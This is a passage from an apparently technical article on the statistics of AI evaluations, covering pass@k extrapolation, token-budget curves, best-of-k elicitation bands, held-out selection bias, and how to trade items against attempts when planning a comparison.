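| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
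| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

(The first column differs slightly from the earlier table because it allows items with no success in 10,000 attempts a small chance of success.)

The forecasts are within about four percentage points, which may be good enough for planning. But on GSM8K the forecast is too low by a factor of about 200, because a smooth distribution fitted to 126 easy items doesn't account for one very hard one. These errors come from the Beta assumption rather than a lack of data, since the 64-attempt counts nearly determine the answer here. A bootstrap interval around such a forecast would not reflect these errors, because the same Beta family is fitted to every redraw.

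### Priors and the items nobody has solved

Bayesian methods express the assumption as a prior distribution, which describes what success probabilities are plausible before the attempts. Hariri and colleagues give each item a uniform prior and estimate the single-attempt success rate (k = 1). This prior has little influence on that estimate once there are many attempts, but it would dominate a forecast for a large budget.

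Take an item with no success in 64 attempts. Under a uniform prior, its expected chance of a success within 640 attempts is

1 − 65/705 = 0.91.

The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.70. For 30 unsolved items, the two priors predict about 27 and 21 eventual solutions, but the true number could be zero.

A hierarchical model reduces this arbitrariness by learning the prior from all the items together. If most items are either easy or apparently impossible, the model assigns a high probability that another item with no successes is impossible too. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model for error bars on a benchmark's pass@k. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, use this pooling to estimate curves from few attempts on three programming benchmarks. They found that including a separate share of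 impossible items was particularly informative when many success probabilities were near zero.

This addresses the failure of the Beta distribution in the example above. But n attempts still cannot distinguish an impossible item from one with a very small p, so the estimated share of impossible items depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of p for the rest.

### A forecast checked at k = 4,096

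Yang put extrapolation to a direct test with a more flexible model. Five versions of one base model, four trained with GRPO and one trained on worked solutions, each made 256 attempts at 3,000 new mathematics problems, as did the base. Yang fitted a joint distribution of success probabilities for each version and the base without assuming a Beta or any other standard shape, and recorded the forecasts. The models then made 4,096 fresh attempts at the 700 hardest problems. (The others contribute almost nothing to the differences beyond k = 256.)

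The forecasts were good near the range of the data. They placed the GRPO crossovers between k = 196 and 321, and the measured curves crossed between 178 and 234. At k = 4,096, the forecasts were nearly useless. The 90% intervals contained the measured differences but were about six points wide, while the differences were all below one point. One GRPO model was forecast to lead by 1.2 points but trailed by 0.3, and the version trained on worked solutions was forecast to trail by 0.3 points but led by 0.8.

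Yang explains the failure with two items, one with p = 0.001 and the other with p = 0.00001. Each most likely has no success in 256 attempts. Within 4,096 attempts, a model would solve the first with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.04.

Yang therefore advises evaluators to sample at the budgets they want to make claims about. Where that costs too much, Singh and Singh recommend reporting the range consistent with the data beside any forecast, and testing the forecast on a budget held back from the fit. An evaluator with 128 attempts per item could fit the model to 16 of them and compare its forecast for k = 128 with the direct estimate. A close match would support an eightfold extrapolation from 16 attempts, but it would be weaker evidence for extrapolating from 128 to 1,024, because that depends on items too hard to have affected the test.

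## What changes when the budget is tokens or elicitation effort?

When the budget is a number of attempts, each attempt is an independent draw with the same chance of success. When the budget is tokens, later tokens in an attempt continue the work of earlier ones. When it is elicitation effort, the evaluator tries several configurations (prompts, tools or settings) and keeps the best one. With either of these last two budgets, the evaluator has to reconsider what to resample.

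### Reading a token curve off one long attempt

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent succeeds with 1, 2, 5 and 10 million tokens. They could make separate attempts under each limit, but it takes fewer tokens to let every attempt run to 10 million and record when it first succeeds, which also gives the success rate at every smaller budget.

In the second design, let T be the number of tokens an attempt has used when it first succeeds. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of T, just as it was earlier for the number of the first successful attempt. If an attempt reaches the limit without succeeding, we know only that T is larger than the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with it.

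In an example with five items, each item gets one attempt with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three attempts succeed, at 1, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the other two do not succeed within the limit. The estimated success rate is 20% from 1 million tokens, 40% from 2 million and 60% from 6 million. The curve stops at 10 million because no attempt went past that budget.

With one attempt at each of m independent items, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band described earlier applies directly. For 71 items, it extends 16 percentage points either side of the curve. With several attempts per item, the evaluator can let y_i(t) be the share of item i's attempts that have succeeded by t tokens, then compute a sup-t band over a fine grid of token counts. The grid should start at a budget, fixed in advance, where more than a handful of items have successes, because the normal approximation fails at smaller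 budgets.

How to count an attempt that ends early depends on why it ended. Suppose one of the two unsuccessful attempts in the example stopped at 3 million tokens. If the agent gave up, the attempt is a failure at every budget, and the curve still reaches 60%. If a server crashed, we don't know whether the agent would have succeeded with more tokens. The standard method for such data, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses only the attempts still running at each point. Two were still running at 6 million tokens and one of them succeeded, so the estimated failure rate falls from 60% to 30% and the curve reaches 70%. Simultaneous bands exist for this estimator too, such as the one Hall and Wellner published in 1980. They assume that attempts are independent and that those that stopped early were no less likely to succeed than those that continued.

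### What agent evaluations have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published several curves of this kind. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts per item without feedback and five in which it was told whether each submitted answer was correct. Models could submit repeatedly within an attempt, and the curve counted the attempt as a success from the first correct submission onward.

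| Benchmark | Items | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M to 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M to 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

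Each increase starts from the largest budget published evaluations typically use, so a small gain may only mean the usual budget was already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The margins in the table describe variation between models. They do not show how much one model's gain might change on other items, which matters most for FrontierMath, where 11.7 points equals 1.4 items. To estimate this, the evaluator resamples items, scoring each by the share of its attempts that first succeed between the two budgets. A cumulative curve never falls, so the gain cannot be negative, and a single first success between the budgets proves that the true gain is above zero. The interval is needed only to judge the size of the gain.

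McFadyen and colleagues describe a curve as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rises at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points over the doubling. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts under each feedback condition, so one late success adds 1.7 points, and a curve counts as levelled off only if no attempt first succeeded in the last doubling. Even if the 60 attempts were independent, seeing no such successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. The threshold is meant as a descriptive convention, and a levelled-off curve should not be read as evidence that more tokens would be useless.

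Early stopping is also common in these data. A separate language model ended an attempt when the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, 49.5% of attempts succeeded, this rule ended 46.2%, and only 4.2% used up their tokens. The stopped attempts are counted as failures, so the curve describes the agent together with the stopping rule. Treating them as censored would probably overestimate the success rate, because an agent that keeps repeating a wrong answer is less likely to succeed than one still exploring. To estimate the curve without the rule, an evaluator has to let a sample of the stopped attempts continue.

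AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On the 71-task suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe, that would be about six tasks, and the exact 95% interval for six out of 71 is 3% to 18%. The 8% figure also depends on the number of attempts. A task that a model solves by 10 million tokens in one attempt out of 20 will usually look unsolvable at that budget after five attempts. AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to demonstrate the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

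Some agent benchmarks have only one or two items. AISI compared seven models on two simulated computer networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack, and found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The 32 steps are not independent items, because an agent stuck on one step may never reach the next. The bootstrap can therefore resample only whole attempts, and the resulting band applies only to these two networks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) similarly resamples sessions to calculate 95% intervals for four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. If a session is one attempt at a task, these intervals don't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

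### Time horizons and costs

Token limits also affect summaries built on success rates. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled human, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimated that the best current models had a horizon on its cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours when limited to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

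AISI quotes these figures without intervals. An evaluator could compute intervals by resampling tasks, keeping all models' attempts on a task together, and refitting every horizon and both trends in each resample.

The same data give the cost of a success. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt stops at its first success or at a limit of c tokens, and F(t) is the success rate at t tokens, the expected number of tokens per success is

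∫ (1 − F(t)) dt / F(c), for t from 0 to c.

In the five-item example, a limit of 2 million tokens uses 9 million tokens for two successes, or 4.5 million each. A limit of 10 million uses 29 million tokens for three successes, or 9.7 million each. The 2 million limit uses the fewest tokens per success, but its success rate is only 40% and it misses one of the three successes found at 10 million. The limit with the fewest tokens per success suits someone deciding how to deploy an agent but is too low for an evaluator asking what the agent can do, although AISI suggests that finding it can maximise the capability an evaluation reveals without excessive token use. This limit is also unstable in small samples. Without the item solved at 2 million tokens, it would be 1 million.

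METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, proposes comparing agents with people through an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress. The agent's curve of performance against spending and the expected human curve are both estimates, so the point where they meet needs an interval like the one described earlier for the first budget at which a model falls behind.

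### When a long attempt is not a short attempt continued

Reading the scores at every budget from one attempt assumes that the limit has no effect until the agent reaches it. This is reasonable if the limit cuts the agent off without warning, but it fails if the prompt states the budget or the agent can see how many tokens remain. An agent told it has 100 million tokens may explore for the first 10 million, while one told it has 10 million starts on a solution immediately. The long attempts would then understate what the agent can do with a budget of 10 million.

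Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested a related assumption, that a model's accuracy on the first steps of a task does not depend on the task's length. In each of four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompts for longer tasks. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps had little effect on one model and made the other more accurate. The experiments therefore show that the start of a long task can differ from the same steps done on their own, but not that agents pace themselves to a token budget.

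Zhao also proves that results recorded only at the end of tasks cannot reveal such a difference if they are compatible with no difference. For token budgets too, the evaluator therefore needs attempts under at least two limits. For example, an agent could attempt every item once with a stated limit of 10 million tokens and once with 100 million, and the evaluator would record whether it succeeded within the first 10 million each time. If the stated limit makes no difference, an item with only one success should be equally likely to have it under either limit, which an exact binomial test can check.

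The assumption matters for comparisons between one deep attempt and several shallow ones. McFadyen and colleagues split a total budget of B tokens into k attempts of B/k tokens, using the existing attempts' results at B/k tokens instead of running new attempts with the smaller limits. At the largest budget tested, replacing one attempt with ten raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, and on FrontierMath from 62.5% to 65.3%. The FrontierMath gain amounts to two of the 72 model-item combinations. It also rests on exactly ten attempts per item, five with feedback and five without, so k equals n (the number of attempts available), and the pass@k formula pools attempts that may have different success probabilities.

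To put a band around this comparison, an evaluator can subtract the success rate of the long attempts from the estimated pass@k of the short ones, for each item at each B. Applying the usual item multipliers to these differences gives a band over all values of B. The band would show whether the apparent advantage of ten attempts on FrontierMath, which emerged only between 9 and 10 million tokens, is more than noise.

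### How a token limit can create or hide a crossover

Even when the main budget is a number of attempts, each attempt has a token limit. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 mathematics items under three limits:

| Tokens per attempt | Base attempts cut off | DeepScaleR attempts cut off | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | none visible |
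| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible from k = 27, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | supported, first loss between k = 9 and 33 |

The base model writes longer responses, so a tight limit hurts it more. Much of DeepScaleR's 19-point lead at 8,000 tokens came from its ability to finish within the limit. Raising the limit helped the base model more and exposed a late loss.

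Changing the token limit can reverse which model scores higher. On 542 programming items with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model at k = 1, and neither fell significantly behind it at any k. A 2,000-token limit cut off half of the base model's attempts and between 61% and 82% of the trained models'. Both trained models then fell significantly behind at every k up to 64.

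A direct test of whether the token limit changes the late loss needs a band around the difference between two difference curves, with each item keeping the same multiplier under both limits. The three verdicts on the mathematics items don't provide that test, and the estimates at k = 64 under the lowest and highest limits differ by only two points. If the model doesn't know the limit, the evaluator can save money by generating every response with a 32,000-token limit and checking which ones had finished by 8,000 tokens. This also pairs the results attempt by attempt, which removes most of the noise from the comparison of limits.

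Some imbalance remained even at 32,000 tokens on Yang's separate benchmark of 1,060 competition problems, where the limit cut off 7.8% of the base model's attempts and 0.7% of DeepScaleR's. If some of the base model's unfinished attempts would have been correct, DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 is smaller than it appears and its deficit at large k is larger. Only the smaller lead could undo the crossover. Yang found that the crossover remains supported even if up to 83% of the base model's failed, cut-off attempts would have succeeded. In that case, the base model gains about 6.5 points at k = 1, and DeepScaleR's lead shrinks from 7.6 points to about one.

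### The best of k configurations

Elicitation effort can also be a budget on the horizontal axis. The tuning curves of Lourie and colleagues have this form, with training settings as the configurations. Let Y be the score of one randomly chosen configuration, and let F(y) be the probability that Y is at most y. The best of k independent configurations scores at most y only if all k do, so its distribution function is

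F(y)^k.

Pass@k for a single item is the special case in which each score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. F(0) is then 1 − p, and the best of k attempts is 0 with probability (1 − p)^k.

The natural bootstrap redraws configurations, since these are what the search samples. As mentioned earlier, though, a redraw cannot beat the best observed score. With 50 configurations, the best of a redrawn 50 is exactly the observed maximum in 64% of redraws, because

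1 − (49/50)^50 = 0.64.

The redraws therefore show almost no upward uncertainty at large k. In Lourie and colleagues' simulations with 50 configurations, coverage of the bootstrap's nominal 95% pointwise intervals was close to 95% at the start of the curve but fell sharply as k grew. Redrawing items for a pass@k curve doesn't cause this problem for budgets up to n.

The solution is to put a band around F first. If scores vary continuously, F at the i-th lowest of n scores has a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, whatever the shape of F. This gives an interval for F at each observed score. The evaluator can then simulate uniform random numbers to find the common confidence level at which all n intervals hold together with the desired probability. Because F never decreases, the limits at the observed scores also bound it between them.

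Raising both limits to the power k gives limits for the distribution of the best score among k configurations. The evaluator can then read off the median, which a search of k configurations has an even chance of reaching. At the median, F equals 0.5^(1/k). For k = 10 this is 0.933, so the best configuration in a typical search of ten is at about the 93rd percentile of all configurations.

These bands are exact because every value of F between 0 and 1 corresponds to the median at some positive k, which may be fractional. The band therefore contains the whole median curve precisely when the original band contains all of F. If k is limited to whole numbers of configurations, coverage is at least as high. Lourie and colleagues checked the result in 1,024 simulated searches of 48 configurations each, using score distributions fitted to real training runs of two language models. Coverage matched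 the target at every confidence level.

Bands for the average best score are also valid, but they are conservative and need scores with known upper and lower bounds. They are wider because a tiny, undetected chance of a perfect score can raise an average considerably while barely changing the median.

### How many configurations an upper limit needs

Bounding the first k points of the curve with 80% confidence requires about 6.25 × k configurations. With 50 configurations, the upper limit is therefore informative only up to k = 8. Beyond that, the data do not rule out arbitrarily high scores.

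The rule follows from the 80% band, which after n configurations allows a probability of about 4.3/n that a new configuration beats the best so far. At that probability, a search of k configurations has an even chance of finding one that does when k is about 0.69n/4.3, or n/6.25. The band for F doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so the rule is not specific to the model on which Lourie and colleagues measured it. A constant-width Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band from 48 configurations would bound only the first four points, compared with about seven for the band used here.

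This matters for capability evaluations, where the important claim is often that further elicitation would not reveal much more capability. Trying fifty prompts can show that a model reaches some level, but it is much weaker evidence that fifty new prompts would not reach a higher one.

Point estimates can be misleading. Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers using 25 configurations each. In one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 13 or 20 configurations, depending on the estimator, but in another sample of the same size it never did. The bands showed that neither sample contained enough data to determine whether the second classifier overtakes the first.

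In a second example, the 80% bands for two versions of the language model DeBERTa did not overlap, and Lourie and colleagues call this strong evidence that the newer version is better. But the probability that two 80% bands both contain their true curves is only guaranteed to be at least 60%, and raising that guarantee to 95% would require 97.5% bands.

### Applying the bands to prompts and agents

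The same method works for prompts or for the software around an agent, provided that the evaluator can draw configurations at random from a defined set, such as combinations of 20 instructions, five collections of tools and several limits on the number of steps. The curve depends on the set, so a model looks easier to elicit with a small set of good configurations than with a large set full of bad ones. Two models are comparable only if the evaluators agree on the sets beforehand.

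In most elicitation, an engineer reads the agent's failed attempts, fixes a problem and tries again, so each configuration depends on the earlier ones and F^k no longer describes the best of k. The whole search is then the independent unit. The evaluator can repeat the search with different teams, or with different random seeds if it is automated, and treat each search's curve as one observation. This is expensive, and three or four searches are too few for a reliable bootstrap.

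Benchmark scores also violate the assumption that scores are continuous. On 100 items with one attempt each, a configuration has only 101 possible scores, so ties are common. Bands built from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is related to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, remain valid but are wider. Lourie and colleagues leave open whether their narrower bands are also valid for such scores.

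Finally, every configuration is scored on the same items. If those items happen to be easy for a model, all its scores will be too high, and trying more configurations will not reveal this. The band describes the best score on this benchmark, so it cannot replace a band that resamples items.

### Choosing and scoring on the same items

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, like the largest gap on a difference curve. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each prompt once on each of 100 items. Each score then has a standard error of five points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would average about 59% with 20 prompts and 62.5% with 100. The curve rises with the number of prompts even though they are all equally good.

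All the prompts are tested on the same items, so their errors are usually correlated, and the shared part of the error doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. A correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 4.7 points for 20 prompts. Xu and colleagues estimate the same kind of bias when they estimate the luck in the leading SWE-bench Verified score, but for competing systems instead of prompts.

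The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of items and score it on another. To get a whole curve, the evaluator ranks the n configurations from worst to best on the selection items. In a random group of k configurations, the one ranked i is the best with probability

C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k).

The held-out curve at k is the average of the configurations' held-out scores, weighted by these probabilities. In an invented example, four prompts score 42%, 48%, 54% and 60% on the selection items, and 40%, 50%, 55% and 52% on the held-out items:

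| Prompts tried | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the selection items | 51.0% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| Held-out score of the chosen prompt | 49.3% | 52.7% | 52.8% | 52.0% |

Elicitation seems to add nine points on the selection items, but it adds fewer than three on the held-out items. The held-out curve can fall because the prompt that scores highest on the selection items may not be the best one.

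The same weights apply to each held-out item's results, so the curve is an average of per-item curves, and the usual multiplier bootstrap gives a band around it. This band treats the tried configurations and their ranking as fixed. The held-out items must also come from different sources than the selection items, because otherwise a prompt tuned to one template will look good on both sets.

On average, the chosen configuration's held-out score is no higher than the true success rate of the best configuration tried, because selection sometimes picks the wrong one. The best score on the selection items is, on average, no lower than that rate. An evaluator concerned about dangerous capabilities should report both curves, since the held-out score alone can understate what the best configuration achieves.

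Selection can also happen within a single attempt. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues credited each attempt with its highest-scoring submission, as graded by a language model. With a success threshold of 0.38, using ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 50.1% to 78.4%. Measured against two stronger graders, the grader's errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel in an average over many submissions, but they do not cancel when the analysis keeps only the highest score.

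Suppose a model's answers to an item all deserve a score of 0.20. With normally distributed errors of that size, a single submission passes the threshold 23% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten would pass 92% of the time. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the grader tends to make similar errors on the same item, but part of the 28-point gain could still be grading noise. The same noise could help explain why HealthBench scores fell most when only the first or last submission counted. Regrading the chosen submissions with an independent grader would measure how much of the gain is real, as held-out items do for prompts.

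## How many items and attempts does a comparison of curves need?

A comparison that shows no loss is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. That depends on m, the number of items, and n, the number of attempts each model makes at each item.

### What extra items and extra attempts do

On item i, the true difference in pass@k between models A and B is

Δ_i(k) = (1 − q_i)^k − (1 − p_i)^k,

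where p_i and q_i are their success probabilities. The evaluator observes only a noisy estimate of this, y_i(k), and averages it over the m items. The variance of the estimated curve is therefore the variance of y_i(k) divided by m, which combines the two sources of error introduced at the start:

variance of estimated D(k) = (variance of Δ_i(k) between items + average attempt noise within an item) / m.

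As before, more attempts shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more items shrink the contribution of both.

The share of the variance that comes from attempt noise changes with k. At k = 1, the attempt noise is the average of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), divided by n. In Yang's comparison of DeepScaleR with its base model on 1,060 competition problems, 128 attempts per item made this term small. The published band implies a total variance of about 0.018 per item. Given the two models' average success rates (0.68 and 0.60), attempt noise can contribute at most 0.0036, or 20% of that total. Unlimited attempts would therefore narrow the interval at k = 1 by at most 11%. At k = 128, where each item's estimated pass@k is either 0 or 1, the base model's attempt noise alone could account for up to 60% of the variance.

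### Spending a million attempts

Yang repeated the simulations described earlier for studies of different sizes. The table shows how often the dominance test detected each of two losses in four designs that each use about one million attempts. DeepScaleR's loss was 1.1 percentage points at k = 256, and ProRL's was 0.9, both in evaluations with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Items × attempts per model | DeepScaleR, 5% threshold | DeepScaleR, 1% threshold | ProRL, 5% threshold | ProRL, 1% threshold |
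|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 × 64 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 × 128 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 × 256 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 × 512 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

For DeepScaleR at the 1% threshold, spreading the attempts over 4,000 items instead of 1,000 raises power from 0.49 to 0.88. More attempts per item also help. With 1,000 items and a 5% threshold, power rises from 0.45 at 128 attempts per item to 0.63 at 256 and 0.75 at 512. Using 2,000 items with 256 attempts each gives a power of 0.89, with the same total number of attempts as 1,000 items with 512 each.

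ProRL's loss is harder to detect. The earlier design, with 1,000 items and 256 attempts, has a power of only 0.21, and Yang concludes that a power of 0.80 requires 8,000 items. That number is high partly because the designs double the number of items at each step. Power is 0.76 with 4,000 items and 0.98 with 8,000, and interpolation suggests that about 4,400 would be enough for 0.80.

These calculations assume that the fitted losses are the true losses. DeepScaleR's loss at this token limit did not reappear on 500 new items, so the true loss may be smaller. The number of items needed is proportional to the inverse square of the loss, so detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many items.

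### Attempts must reach the largest budget

The ProRL results also show a limit to the advice to prefer more items over more attempts. With 64 attempts per item, power is only 0.09 even with 32,000 items. ProRL's estimated curve doesn't fall below its base model's until k = 56, so a study that stops at 64 can detect little of the loss. DeepScaleR's curve crosses its base model's at k = 27, so 64 attempts work almost as well as 128 there.

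Chen and colleagues' estimator works only for budgets up to n, the number of attempts per item, so n must be at least K, the largest budget the evaluator wants to read from the curve. Once n reaches K, Yang recommends adding items rather than more attempts.

A comparison at a large K can average fewer than K attempts per item, because easy items need few. In the test at k = 4,096 described earlier, Yang made the full 4,096 attempts only on the 700 of 3,000 problems where at least one of the six models had eight or fewer successes in 256 attempts. This took about 3.6 million attempts per model instead of 12.3 million.

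Many attempts cannot make up for a very small benchmark. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, makes 128 attempts per item on two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, but 16 on benchmarks with 500 problems. It gives the reason that hard problems need a larger budget to show what a method can reach. That choice of K is reasonable, but at k = n = 128 each item again counts only as solved or unsolved. For two models to differ significantly in an exact two-sided test at the 5% level, one must solve at least six items that the other does not, even if the other solves none that the first misses. On 30 items, that is a gap of 20 percentage points.

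### How much can repetition help?

Zhou and colleagues used their repeated runs on LeetCode problems to ask how much repetition can improve a single model's score. Write σ² for the variance of success probabilities between items and w for the average of p(1 − p). With R runs per item, the variance of the score is (σ² + w/R)/m. Going from one run to infinitely many therefore reduces it by a factor of

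1 + w/σ²,

which they call the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34 across the 14 models with consistent settings, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. An interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%.

If new items cost nothing, one run per item is the most precise use of a fixed number of runs. But good items are expensive to write and check. If an item costs a and a run costs b, a total budget of C pays for C/(a + Rb) items, and the variance becomes

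(σ² + w/R)(a + Rb)/C.

The terms that depend on R are σ²bR and wa/R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best R = √(wa / (σ²b)).

On this benchmark, w/σ² was about 0.28, so five runs per item is the best choice if an item costs as much as 88 runs. The exact cost ratio matters little. If an item costs ten times as much as that, about 16 runs would be best, but using five widens the interval by only 1.3%. If it costs a tenth as much, using five widens the interval by 9%.

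### Why the two studies use such different numbers of attempts

Both studies favour more items over more attempts, but five runs are plenty for most purposes in one, while the other uses hundreds. This is partly because the number of attempts needed depends on the budget being measured. A single-attempt success rate needs one attempt per item, while pass@128 needs at least 128.

Pairing can also raise the ceiling. Suppose two models each have σ² = 0.18 and w = 0.055, close to the values for GPT-4.1 and Qwen-Plus in Zhou and colleagues' data. Each model then has a ceiling of 1.31. If their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across items, most of the variation in difficulty cancels, and the variance between items in the difference is 2 × 0.18 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.036. The attempt noise still adds up, to 2 × 0.055 = 0.11. The ceiling for the difference is therefore 1 + 0.11/0.036 ≈ 4.1,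 so unlimited repetition would halve the width of the interval compared with one attempt per item.

Wang found this pattern in real comparisons. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, attempt noise in the difference between two models was usually larger than the variation between items. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from the attempts, which implies a ceiling above 5. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, attempt noise was larger than the variation between items at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

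The ceiling is low because Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and most of their problems were either always or never solved. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in an example by Miller, the ceiling would be 3. Lowering the temperature is not a good way to avoid attempt noise. In another of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero turns evenly spread probabilities into certain successes and certain failures, which removes the attempt noise but triples the variance between items.

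The ceiling of 1.34 is therefore a poor guide to comparisons of curves, and Zhou and colleagues warn against applying it at the higher temperatures common in pass@k studies. Yang's simulations are better suited to such comparisons, but they assume new items are free and independent, and cover only mathematics. An evaluator who has to pay for items can combine Zhou and colleagues' cost argument with Yang's variance of paired differences.

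### Planning a study with 200 items

Suppose an evaluator has 200 independent items and can run 51,200 attempts, or 25,600 per model. The evaluator wants to know whether a trained model falls behind its base model on tasks of this kind. Before collecting data, the evaluator fixes the target as the task population, the budget grid as every whole number from 1 to K = 64, and the error rate as 5%.

The choice of target comes first because it determines how much more attempts can help. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point gain in pass@1 with 80% power, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The calculation leaves out variation between items, so it applies only to the fixed benchmark. In an intermediate case, the target is a fixed benchmark but the evaluator runs only a random part of it. *Second-Order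 Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of language models as graders, shows that the variance from the choice of items is then multiplied by 1 − M/N, where M is the number of items run and N the number in the benchmark. This factor is 0.6 when the evaluator runs 200 of 500 items, and zero when the evaluator runs all 500.

The evaluator next runs a pilot in which both models make 128 attempts at 40 of the items, which uses a fifth of the attempts. The evaluator splits each item's attempts into two halves of 64 and estimates the difference between the models at k = 64 from each half. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the covariance of the two estimates across items estimates the variance between items. Half of the average squared difference between the two estimates gives the attempt noise with 64 attempts. To get the noise with 128, the evaluator subtracts the variance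 between items from the variance of the estimates that use all 128 attempts. Suppose the variance between items is 0.013, and the attempt noise is 0.030 with 64 attempts and 0.0126 with 128. These values are invented, but the total variance with 128 attempts, 0.0256, matches DeepScaleR's comparison at k = 64.

Estimates of variance between items are too high if they ignore the noise left in each item's average. In Wang's test on MATH-500 with five attempts per item, failing to correct for this noise produced errors of about 70% in the paired variance, even with 2,000 resampled items. Estimating attempt noise from the spread of a few whole-benchmark scores is imprecise. With 100 items and five runs, estimates from Wang's item-level formula were about 500 times less variable.

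With these numbers, the evaluator can compare designs. A true gap has an 80% chance of pushing the band away from zero at a given budget if it equals the critical value plus 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above −0.84. With DeepScaleR's critical value of 2.55, the detectable gap is 3.39 standard errors:

| Items × attempts per model | Total attempts | Standard error at k = 64 | Detectable gap |
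|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 64 | 51,200 | 1.04 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 × 128 | 51,200 | 1.13 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 × 256 | 51,200 | 1.39 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 × 256 | 102,400 | 0.98 points | 3.3 points |

(The rows with 256 attempts assume half the noise of 128 attempts. For pass@k, doubling the attempts reduces the noise by at least half.)

If an evaluator has only 200 items, the best use of the money is to make 128 attempts at each. Writing 200 more items would lower the detectable gap only from 3.8 to 3.5 points. If those items cost as much as 51,200 attempts, or 256 attempts per item, buying the attempts is better because it lowers the gap to 3.3 points.

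None of these designs would reliably detect a late loss of two points. Even with unlimited attempts at the same 200 items, the smallest detectable gap is 2.7 points, because the variance between items remains. At 128 attempts per item, detecting a two-point gap takes about 740 items, and a one-point gap about 2,900. The evaluator should know this before starting, and can then find more items, accept that only larger losses will be detectable, or restrict the claim to the fixed benchmark. If the claim is restricted, the variance between items no longer adds uncertainty, and the smallest detectable gap falls to about 2.7 points with 128 attempts per item and 1.9 with 256.

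Naming k = 64 as the only budget of interest also lowers the critical value to 1.96 and the detectable gap at 200 × 128 to 3.2 points. To get the same precision from the band, the evaluator would need 47% more items.

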